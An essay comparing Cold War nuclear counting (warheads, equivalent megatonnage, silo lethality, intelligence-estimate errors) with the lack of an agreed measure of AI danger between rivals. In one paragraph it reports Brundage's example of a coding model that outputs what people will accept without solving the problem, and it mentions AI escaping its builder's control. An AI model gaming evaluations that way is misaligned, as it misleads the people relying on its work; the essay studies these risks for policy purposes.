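# Countable warheads and contested AI metrics: can rivals agree on the size of a danger?

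## The argument that rivals must measure a danger before they restrain it

In arms control, states that are often hostile to each other limit the weapons they build, hold or use. The agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly set numerical limits. New START, the last of them, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, a limit stated in one short clause of Article II in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*. No one can yet write an equivalent clause for artificial intelligence (AI), because there is no agreed unit to count. The candidates include test scores, computing power, experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe and, since November 2026, a statistic called perplexity, and they produce different results. Some people infer that rivals such as the United States and China will not limit AI until they can agree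 how large the danger is.

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes, and a launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that fires the missile carrying it. One missile can carry several warheads. A megaton is a unit of explosive energy equal to a million tons of TNT. In AI, a frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model.

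### What a threat assessment contains

A threat assessment is a judgement of how much harm an actor, a weapon or an event could do, and how likely that harm is. *Threat Assessment*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes threats by an adversary's capability and intent, or by probability, which suits storms and accidents better. FEMA's *Definitions*, with wording from the US Department of Homeland Security, defines the size of a risk by both its likelihood and its consequences.

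During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy put the odds of war at "between one in three and even", according to Stigler (2016), and some estimates of the dead in a nuclear exchange exceeded 200 million. If war had meant a full exchange, the expected harm (probability times consequence) would have been between about 67 and 100 million deaths. Analysts could calculate the consequence from the number of weapons, their yields and the cities within reach, but the probability was Kennedy's own judgement, which satellite photographs could not have confirmed.

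So even in the nuclear case, rivals counted capabilities and calculated consequences from them, but they never counted intent or probability. The political scientist Robert Jervis warned in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can misfire if the two sides hold different beliefs about the harm a state can inflict or the chance that it will. He thought harm was generally easier to judge than that chance.

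### Legibility, common knowledge and restraint

Legibility is the degree to which outsiders, including rivals, can observe a danger and express it as a quantity they accept. A missile silo that a satellite can photograph is highly legible, but software is much less so. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one.

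Rivals have a shared threat assessment when they judge a danger to be roughly the same size and each knows that the other does. Two governments that reach the same estimate in secret do not have one, because they lack common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each side knows something, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on. New START produced common knowledge by having the United States and Russia exchange data every six months. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2015) lists 1,642 warheads for the United States and 1,643 for Russia as of 1 September 2014.

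Rivals can also state a common judgement without using a number. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States, meeting in Shenzhen, reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026; White House, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The declaration's four points contain no figure for weapons or deaths, and none concerns AI. The presidents agreed on it even though New START had expired that February, leaving the United States and Russia with no bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) observed in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. However, a declaration is weaker evidence of what leaders believe than of what they are willing to sign.

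Restraint here means a deliberate limit on building, testing or using a capability, whether or not a treaty sets that limit. Scharre and Lamberth describe tacit restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, which held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement. They also describe a unilateral case, in which Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet during the First World War after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with it.

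### The premises

The argument combines claims that usually appear separately. Set out in order, they are:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's nuclear forces.
2. Their counts roughly agreed.
3. The count tracked the danger, so that a larger number meant more destruction.
4. Agreement on the danger helped turn mutual fear into restraint.
5. AI has no measure with these properties.
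6. Mutual fear of AI will therefore not become restraint until it has one.

Sarah Kreps makes several parts of this argument in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Nuclear systems, Kreps writes, were "hardware-bound, visible, and countable". AI has no equivalent of missiles to count, because the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. She argues that states that cannot see what a rival has will assume the worst, arm in response and perhaps strike early. Her evidence is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers were deeply uncertain about each other and crises occurred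 in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. This is a loose correlation, since the superpowers also had real disputes over those places that better intelligence would not have settled.

Kreps goes beyond the sixth claim and argues that states and companies can at least partly supply the missing measure. She thinks published evaluations, compute footprints and disclosures about models could let governments follow each other's progress, and that fast, visible development might be safer than a long period in which progress is unclear.

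The claim that the count tracked the danger may also be stronger than the argument needs. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what the technology can do. If he is right, even an excellent measure would be useless unless both sides trusted it, and with that trust a poor one could be enough to steady them.

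The causal claim, that agreement helped turn fear into restraint, is the hardest to test. The superpowers had both counts and treaties, but the first may not have caused the second. Scharre and Lamberth offer other reasons why complicated nuclear agreements succeeded: only two parties had to agree, the rules applied in peacetime, and each success probably made the next one easier. Causation might even have run the other way, with negotiators producing the common numbers after their governments had decided to talk.

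The argument also has a logical gap. Agreement *helped* in one case, but that does not show that restraint is impossible without it. The nuclear record supports "not until" only with the added premise that nothing else can serve the same purpose. On a strong reading of the argument, legibility is necessary for restraint, and a single clear case of rivals who restrained themselves without an agreed measure would refute it. On a weak reading, legibility makes restraint more likely or longer-lasting. One counterexample would not refute that claim, and testing it would require comparing many cases with and without an agreed measure.

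A third possibility is that clear information can do harm. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on AI strategy, argues that lasting uncertainty pushes states to cooperate, because no state can be confident of winning when it does not know what the next systems will do or what its rival has built or stolen. Clear information could be worse, because a government that learned it was losing might take extreme measures, including nuclear ones. This is close to the reverse of Kreps's view. The essay also contains a difficulty for its own position, which is that different actors interpret the same uncertainty differently. One side's sensible hedging looks like aggression to the other, so uncertainty that makes one government cautious may lead its rival to speed up.

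### Seeing a danger, agreeing on its size, verifying a limit

A measure can help a state see that a danger exists, help rivals agree on how large it is, and, once they have set a limit, help each check that the other is keeping to it. Writers on AI often treat these three uses as one, although the nuclear record has clear examples of one without another.

New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry a maximum of 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the negotiators chose an arbitrary number. The rule worked well for checking compliance, but it understated what a loaded bomber could destroy by a factor of up to 20.

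Inspectors can verify a treaty without estimating the size of the danger. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that the two looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. The signatures identified the missile without measuring how many people it could kill. In 1962, Americans had estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill, but no treaty limited either side's arsenal.

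The distinction narrows some well-known objections to AI arms control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike. An inspector would therefore need access to algorithms, training data and deployment plans, and a rival could exploit whatever the inspector learned. This is a serious obstacle to verifying a limit, but it has no direct bearing on whether Washington and Beijing can agree about the danger. They might agree exactly on an estimate and still refuse to open their data centres to each other.

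Scharre and Lamberth treat clarity about what an agreement forbids and the ability to check compliance as separate conditions of success, and they think both are hard to achieve with AI. A ban on AI would be less clear than a ban on gas, because people disagree about what counts as AI. And a state could update its software after inspectors had left, far more quickly than it could build missiles. But clarity in their sense concerns only what is forbidden. A complete ban on gas requires no estimate of how many people gas would kill, and no unit for counting it, since the permitted amount is zero. Rivals most need an agreed quantity when they want to keep some of a thing and limit the rest, as most governments probably do with AI.

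### Danger from a rival and danger from the technology

A warhead can go off by accident, but the main danger is that a rival will decide to use it. A rival could also use AI to do harm, through cyberattacks or by designing better weapons, but AI may also endanger the country that builds it. Miles Brundage, in his paper for Kreps and colleagues, writes that developers know how to build ever-smarter systems but do not yet know how to understand or control them reliably. One of his examples is a coding model that produces what it predicts people will accept as a solution, without solving the problem.

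Governments have to assess the two dangers differently. To judge the danger from a rival, a government needs to know the rival's capability and intent. If the danger is a system escaping its builder's control, the builder's intent matters much less, and the government has to assess its own models too. If a failure in either country would harm both, each also has to judge how careful the other is, and it can't learn that from a count of models or chips.

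The reasons for restraint also differ between warheads and AI. A state that disarms alone remains exposed to its rival's warheads. But a state convinced that it would lose control of its own next model has reason to stop whatever its rival does, and can decide this without a common unit. If it fears only that its rival will have the stronger model, the lack of a common unit is a reason to speed up. Rivals could therefore agree about one of these AI dangers and disagree about the other, and a single figure for "the danger of AI" would hide the disagreement.

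James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent. He worries more about a third kind of danger, that individuals and small groups will use AI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The United States and China could both fear this without agreeing on how much they threaten each other.

### Supporters and critics of the nuclear analogy

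People have disagreed for years about whether nuclear weapons are a useful comparison for AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes one camp that finds the comparison a useful guide to competition between great powers and another that finds it a distraction from what is new about AI. The critics it cites include Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, who wrote "The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI" for the think tank Chatham House in 2023. McNamara wants to borrow more widely from the nuclear record, including reciprocal steps to reduce risk and the moral taboo on nuclear weapons, which does not depend on a count.

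In a 2023 article that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison named three ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. AI is also digital, while nuclear weapons need large physical plants. Finally, AI may change substantially while diplomats are negotiating, whereas nuclear weapons evolved over decades. They nonetheless recommended talks with China.

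Fujimoto and Benz defend the analogy because the stakes are comparable, no other field has so long a record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already know the concepts. The last reason supports teaching with the analogy but doesn't show that it is sound. They also concede a difference that is crucial to the whole argument: nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and AI has no equivalent. Vaynman and Volpe are harsher, and reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because of a related difference. The agency's inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant and learn little about the host's conventional forces, but an inspector of a frontier model might learn a great deal about the host's army and economy.

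## From warheads and megatons to an estimate of destruction

The argument's third premise, that the count of nuclear weapons tracked the danger, is only partly right, because the destruction also depends heavily on where the weapons are aimed. In *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001) simulated two American attacks on Russia for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. In the first, about 1,300 warheads aimed at Russia's nuclear forces killed 8 to 12 million people. In the second, a single submarine's load of 192 warheads, aimed at cities, killed about 35 million from blast alone.

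### Equivalent megatonnage

Total explosive yield is the obvious single figure for an arsenal, but it is misleading. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the distance, while the area destroyed grows only with the square. A weapon with eight times the yield therefore reaches twice as far and destroys four times the area. Analysts correct for this with equivalent megatonnage (EMT), which for yields up to about one megaton is:

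EMT = Y^(2/3), where Y is the yield in megatons.

A 1-megaton warhead counts as 1. A 0.1-megaton warhead counts as about 0.215, so ten of them, with the same total yield, count as about 2.15. *Science and society test VIII* (Hafemeister, 1983) gives the general rule that dividing a fixed yield among n warheads multiplies the destroyed area by the cube root of n. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, used the same reasoning when senators asked him about a treaty that would stop the United States from developing a 100-megaton bomb. According to Time's *Defense*, he answered that dividing an attack among several weapons would destroy more than using one very large weapon.

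This is one reason both countries built MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. MIRVs also made launchers a poor unit of measurement. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on forces for 1968 to 1972 considers a possible Soviet force of 150 SS-9 missiles with six warheads each. That force would have 150 launchers but 900 warheads.

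Equivalent megatonnage allows weapons to be compared, but it does not show how much area each would destroy. *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*, a page of the reference site Atomic Archive, puts the area destroyed by one megaton at 80 square miles. Our World in Data's *Estimated destroyable area by nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025) assumes 20. The figure depends partly on how much damage counts as destruction, so two analysts could agree on an arsenal's equivalent megatonnage and still disagree by a factor of four about the area at risk.

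### Accuracy and the disarming first strike

Equivalent megatonnage is a measure for attacks on cities, which are large, fragile and fixed in place. Leitenberg (2026) treats them as a nearly constant set of targets, so the result of an attack depends mainly on the attacker's arsenal. Missile silos are much stronger. Engineers built the silos of the American Minuteman missile to withstand about 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi) of blast pressure, whereas about 5 psi destroys an ordinary brick house. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, calculate that a half-megaton weapon would have to explode within roughly 300 metres of such a silo to destroy it. A miss of a few hundred metres may therefore leave a silo intact, although it would make little difference in an attack on a city.

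During Senate testimony on SALT II, the US-Soviet arms treaty of 1979, witnesses compared missiles by their lethality, K:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP^2

Circular error probable (CEP), the usual measure of aiming error, is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land, here in nautical miles. Halving the CEP multiplies K by four. Raising the yield eightfold does the same, since 8^(2/3) is 4.

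The chance that one warhead destroys a silo also depends on the silo's hardness, H, in psi. Hafemeister uses the formula P = 1 − e^(−K / (0.22 H^(2/3))), where K is the warhead's lethality. His example is a Soviet SS-18 warhead with a yield of 0.75 megatons and an error of 0.15 nautical miles (about 280 metres). Its lethality is 36.7, which gives it a 65 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo. With twice the error, the chance would fall to about 23 per cent. With the original error, it would have about a 98 per cent chance of destroying a silo hardened to only 300 psi.

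If the Soviet Union had fired 2,000 of these warheads at the 1,000 Minuteman silos, two at each, and 80 per cent had worked, they would have destroyed about 770 silos with the smaller aiming error and about 335 with the larger. The same number of warheads could therefore support a disarming first strike or be useful mainly for retaliation against cities, depending on their accuracy. Satellites can photograph silos, but analysts have to infer a missile's aiming error from tests and other intelligence.

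A fall in megatonnage could even hide a growing threat to missile silos. By Hafemeister's figures, the aiming error of American missiles fell from about 5 miles to a quarter of a mile between 1954 and 1970, and the United States cut the yield of its warheads about a hundredfold. Each warhead nevertheless became roughly nineteen times as lethal against a silo.

Lethality is also a flawed measure of an arsenal. Witnesses added up the lethality of every warhead a country had, but a warhead can destroy only one silo, however high its lethality. The total can therefore rise without putting any more silos at risk.

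The number of civilians killed in such an attack also varies, even when the attacker uses two warheads per silo each time. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, collected official estimates in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979). Two 550-kiloton weapons exploding in the air above each American missile silo would kill about 1 per cent of the population. If one of the two exploded on the ground, the figure would be 3 per cent, and with 3-megaton weapons it would be 8 to 10 per cent.

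### McNamara's assured-destruction tables

McNamara wanted the United States to be able to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after absorbing a surprise attack, and he called this capability assured destruction. His department calculated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities. The version of the table that McKinzie and colleagues reproduce assumes that the Soviet population had limited protection from fallout:

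| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% |

The curve flattens because the largest cities are hit first. The first hundred warheads kill an average of 250,000 people each, and the last four hundred about 22,500 each. McNamara explained that beyond about 850 warheads, the United States would be attacking cities of fewer than 20,000 people.

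He used this result to argue for a smaller budget than the armed services wanted. *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a draft memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, proposed spending $27.3 billion over five years instead of the services' $50.5 billion, and holding the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles. Diminishing returns were only part of his case, which also covered bombers and missile defences, but they gave him a reason to refuse more weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to stop building.

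However, 400 warheads is a less obvious stopping point than this use of the table implies. Industrial damage barely rises after 400, but going from 400 to 800 kills another 26 million people, slightly more than the first hundred warheads do. To stop at 400, someone had to decide that the threat of killing those additional people would not deter the Soviet Union any further.

McNamara told President Kennedy in a 1962 memorandum that the destruction needed for deterrence could not be stated precisely, but that killing 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry seemed a reasonable assumption. The standard later became 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes two of his former officials, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who called the standard a "judgment" that the president, Congress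 and apparently the public had accepted.

The estimates also changed. Enthoven and Smith's figures for the destruction caused by 100 one-megaton equivalents are 15 per cent of the population and 59 per cent of industry, compared with 11 and 50 per cent in the table above. For 200, their figures are 21 and 72 per cent. In a September 1967 speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara said that 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the population. The table gives 28 per cent, which a nationwide Soviet shelter programme would have reduced to 21 per cent. In 1965 his department lowered its estimates of industrial damage, mainly because it had stopped using an index of industrial capacity that gave extra weight to war industries concentrated in a few places.

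Negotiators who balanced warheads one for one would also have left the two countries exposed to unequal harm. In a companion table, 100 Soviet warheads on American cities kill 88 million people, or 42 per cent of the population, compared with 25 million for 100 American warheads on Soviet cities. Much of the difference comes from yield, since the table assumes 10 megatons for each Soviet warhead.

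### The omission of fire

American planners calculated damage from blast and left out fire. Stanford researcher Lynn Eden traces this omission in *Whole World on Fire*. Fire had caused much of the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and later work found that mass fires from modern weapons often cause more death and destruction than the blast. Eden argues that the government therefore underestimated the damage its weapons would do and built far more warheads than its own war plans required.

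One of Eden's examples is a 300-kiloton weapon exploding over the Pentagon. Atomic Archive's review of *Whole World on Fire* (2005) puts the area of the resulting fire at about 45 to 60 square miles. The weapon's equivalent megatonnage is about 0.45. It would therefore destroy about 9 square miles at Our World in Data's 20 square miles per equivalent megaton, and about 36 at Atomic Archive's 80, both less than the area of the fire.

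McKinzie and colleagues show how much estimated deaths depend on the choice of model. For a hypothetical attack by one submarine, with all 192 warheads exploding in the air, they estimate 17.6 million deaths if everyone is in a reinforced-concrete building. A standard blast model gives 34.9 million, and a model of mass fires gives 54.3 million. None of these estimates includes nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

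Specialists disagree about why the planners left fire out. Physics Today's review of *Whole World on Fire* finds no conspiracy and notes that planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. It also criticises Eden's calculations for assuming explosions at heights an Air Force planner would not have chosen. But the lack of a method does not explain the delay after one became available. A letter published as Physics Today's *Book review on fire* recounts Eden's evidence that officials kept postponing a decision on whether to include fire, even after the physicist Harold Brode had shown that the predictions worked well enough. Vice Admiral Michael Colley told Eden that "fire is gravy", because the attack was already so devastating without it. In another letter to Physics Today, a specialist who had spent decades studying blast agreed with Eden that early planning might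 have been different if as much effort had gone into studying fire as blast.

Colley's reasoning makes sense if the purpose is deterrence, because a leader who would not be deterred by 35 million deaths is unlikely to be deterred by 54 million. It is much weaker for deciding how many weapons to buy, because planners who have to achieve a set level of damage will ask for too many weapons if they count only part of the damage each one does.

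### Launchers, warheads, throw-weight or surviving weapons

Henry Kissinger wrote in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that by 1973 the Soviet Union had matched the United States in strategic delivery vehicles and surpassed it in throw-weight. Throw-weight is the weight that a missile can send towards its target, including the warheads and the equipment that releases them. A missile with more throw-weight can carry larger warheads or more of them.

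James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, thought the imbalance was dangerous. According to an official Defense Department history, he considered the 656 American submarine-launched missiles essentially useless against the Soviet Union's 1,360 missile silos because the missiles' warheads were too small and inaccurate. He believed that unless negotiators corrected the American disadvantage in throw-weight, Soviet strategists would eventually realise that they could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. The 656 missiles were more than enough to destroy Soviet cities, so Schlesinger's concern made sense only if an American president would need to attack something other than cities.

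Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, made the best-known version of this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes his view that Soviet leaders, unlike Americans, did not regard nuclear war as unthinkable. He cited their detailed civil defence plans. In his scenario, the Soviet Union destroyed the American land-based missiles and then limited the damage that surviving submarines and bombers could do in return. Throw-weight mattered because a country with a large surplus could use part of its force against the silos and keep enough in reserve to threaten cities.

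Bunn and Tsipis set out the critics' reply. They begin with the calculation that had caused the alarm, which gave two warheads from the newer Soviet missiles an 86 per cent chance of destroying a silo if they worked perfectly. A more plausible reliability of 75 per cent lowers that to 72 per cent, close to the figure of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other uncertainties lower it further. An error shared by a whole group of missiles, such as a slightly wrong model of gravity along their path, does not average out as random errors do. The first warhead to explode can also destroy the next one, an effect known as fratricide. Bunn and Tsipis conclude that Soviet leaders could not have been reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the land-based missiles, which made up only a quarter of American strategic forces.

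They also explain how two competent planners could reach different answers from the same data. A defender who is unsure how accurate the enemy's missiles are will assume they are accurate. An attacker who is equally unsure about its own missiles has to consider the worst plausible outcome, in which they miss. Washington could therefore sincerely fear a strike that Moscow would never have dared launch. Knowing the exact number of missiles would not have closed the gap, because each side was being cautious about a different mistake.

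The critics have a strong case on whether a disarming strike would have worked, but they do not fully answer Nitze's claim about Soviet intentions, which no missile count could confirm. His claim that the Soviet Union could limit the damage is easier to examine. *The Effects of Nuclear War* gives official estimates of 50 to 100 million Soviet deaths in an all-out attack if people stayed where they were. Nitze's scenario therefore depended heavily on evacuation, and American planners could respond to that. McKinzie and colleagues describe a 1979 report by a Pentagon contractor on how to find evacuated people and aim weapons at them.

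McNamara had already suggested measuring the force that would survive an attack, which is a better measure than throw-weight. His memorandum on forces for 1968 to 1972 put the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of payload at $4.5 million for Minuteman II and $14.2 million for the submarine-launched Polaris. When he counted only reliable payload that would survive a heavy Soviet attack, the cost per thousand pounds rose to $62 million for Minuteman and $31.8 million for Polaris. Surviving payload is probably closest to what deterrence requires, but it is the hardest of these quantities to count because it depends on the enemy's accuracy, the warning time and which side fires first. McNamara thought each superpower saw the other's forces as a possible first-strike threat, although each could describe its own as a means of retaliation.

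### What physics settled and what it left to doctrine

Both sides knew from physics that a single nuclear weapon can destroy a city. Two bombs of about 15 and 21 kilotons had killed more than 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945, and each of the one-megaton American warheads in McNamara's calculations was roughly 50 to 70 times as powerful as those bombs. The conclusion holds whichever estimate of the destroyed area is right and whether or not planners include fire, so neither Nitze nor his critics needed to dispute it.

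This supports a narrower version of the third premise. More weapons reaching cities did mean more deaths, although each additional weapon added fewer. Estimating the damage from an attack on silos required knowing the warheads' accuracy and reliability and the hardness of the targets, as well as the number of warheads. Governments also had to decide whether to threaten cities or silos, and how much destruction would deter an enemy. They could not answer those questions with physics, and their answers largely determined how many weapons each side thought it needed.

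McKinzie and colleagues applied McNamara's standard of killing 25 per cent of the population to the world of 1999. Assuming that fire would kill everyone within nine kilometres of each explosion, they calculated that it would take 51 warheads of 475 kilotons to meet the standard in Russia and 124 to meet it in the United States. The United States had more than 7,000 strategic warheads at the time.

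## How American and Soviet estimates differed, and how treaties produced common numbers

All of these calculations start from the number of weapons on each side. For the first fifteen years of the Cold War, the United States did not know how many weapons the Soviet Union had, and its estimates were often several times too high. Soviet planners had an easier task because American officials disclosed most of their missile and bomber numbers in budget documents and congressional testimony. The argument's first two premises, that the superpowers could count each other's forces and that their counts roughly agreed, became true only in the 1960s and 1970s, and only for some weapons.

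### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American intelligence agencies set out their joint view of Soviet forces in National Intelligence Estimates, and any agency could record a dissent. In 1954 they forecast that the Soviets would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. At an air display in Moscow the following year, the same ten Bison bombers apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations, and Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts allowed for aircraft that had stayed on the ground and put the possible total at 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the ten were probably all the Bisons built by then.

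By March 1956 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959, 400 Bisons and 300 Bears. They admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the force's planned size with confidence, so they relied partly on what they thought Soviet leaders would want for a war with the United States. Soviet leaders were losing interest in heavy bombers and turning to missiles. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 equipped as tankers, as Raymond Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Garthoff had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA and later joined the American delegation to the first strategic arms talks.

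Photographs of Soviet aircraft factories taken by U-2 spy planes helped the CIA correct the error. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, compared the estimates of 1957 and 1958 in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In one year, the forecast for 1960 had fallen from 400–600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers to 100–200. But a supposed missile gap had replaced the bomber gap. According to the 1958 estimate, by 1962 or even 1961 the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory.

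US intelligence agencies had been close to the truth about Soviet missiles until 1957, and that year they expected the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. After the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October, the agencies moved that date up to 1958 or 1959 and raised their forecasts sharply. They had fairly good evidence of missile tests, but almost none of deployed missiles. The February 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate* forecast 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Two months later, a working group of analysts reported that the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, was the only operational ICBM site.

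The agencies reviewed the evidence again that August, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and still could not positively identify an operational launching site away from the test range. They tried to calculate how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful. They drew up three illustrative programmes, which would give the Soviet Union 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose the lowest, and the Director of Central Intelligence chose the middle one. The Air Force chose the highest, and a large Soviet threat would help to justify its bombers and missiles.

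The Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were discarding useful evidence. Much of their evidence came from searches that had found no missile sites, and he thought that dismissing it as insufficient led to overestimates. He was right that the missile estimates were too high. However, a failed search is good evidence only if it would probably have found any sites that existed, and in August 1960 the agencies had seen little of the Soviet interior.

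That changed with Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite, which returned its first film the same month. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. In June, their estimates of the existing force had ranged from "a few" launchers to 125. Their September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put it at 10 to 25. The Air Force dissented and said about 50. Garthoff gives the actual number of ICBMs deployed in 1961 as four.

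The table compares the main forecasts with later counts.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 |
| August 1960 | 200, 400 or 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1963 | 105–120 in October 1963 |
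| December 1960 (Air Force only) | Up to 1,200 ICBMs by mid-1965 | 209 in 1965 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963 | 105–120 in October 1963 |

The last forecast was much better than the others, because by then analysts could see launch sites under construction and knew roughly how long a site took to build. They declined to give numbers for later years.

Garthoff blames the earlier errors on a lack of information and a preference for the worst plausible case. Analysts thought an underestimate might bring disaster, while an overestimate would only leave the United States with more protection than it needed. He objects that they treated Soviet plans as fixed. American forces grew in response to the estimates, and Soviet leaders could respond in turn, so exaggerating the threat might help increase it.

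### Wohlstetter, Team B and the underestimates of the 1960s

American forecasts, which had overestimated Soviet missile forces during the missile gap, later underestimated their growth. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that he saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to build a strategic force as large as the American one. By Garthoff's figures, the Soviet Union had 209 ICBM launchers at the time and 1,450 by 1971, when the United States had 1,054.

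In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, compared the forecasts that secretaries of defense had given Congress in the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. He found that even the high end of the forecast range was usually too low. A critic replied in The New York Review of Books that over the previous twenty years the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the official worst case. They disagreed partly because they covered different periods. Wohlstetter's began after the missile gap, while his critic's included both the bomber and missile gaps, when the estimates had been far too high.

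Satellites showed only the silos that existed or were under construction, so they did not prevent the underestimates. To forecast beyond the time it took to build a silo, analysts had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* describes how analysts struggled for most of the 1960s to find criteria for understanding the growth of the ICBM force. Many believed the Soviet Union wanted superiority in everything, but the board responsible for the estimates doubted that Soviet leaders could realistically expect to achieve it.

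Wohlstetter's charge encouraged conservatives who thought the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet power. Advisers to President Gerald Ford wanted outside experts to examine the same secret data. William Colby, the CIA's director, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Cahn (1993), in *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*, describes three outside teams, which studied low-altitude air defences, the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, and Soviet strategic aims. "Team B" usually means the team on strategic aims, which was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and included Paul Nitze.

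According to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team's task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed. That is closer to arguing a case than to answering an open question. The Senate Intelligence Committee later complained that the team represented only one segment of opinion and had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates. Ford's advisory board and the Director of Central Intelligence had agreed that it would instead write alternatives to some of the 1976 estimates. Team B defended its review of old estimates by arguing that the same flaws had persisted through changes of staff, so only a long record could expose them.

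Team B's numerical forecasts were inaccurate. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and Cahn gives the actual number as 235. She also writes that when the team found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it concluded that there might well be one. Cahn had been an arms-control official under President Carter and opposed the military build-up that followed, but her Backfire figure does not depend on her politics. Other forecasts at the time were also too high. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that some analysts expected as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union declared 6,612 in September 1990.

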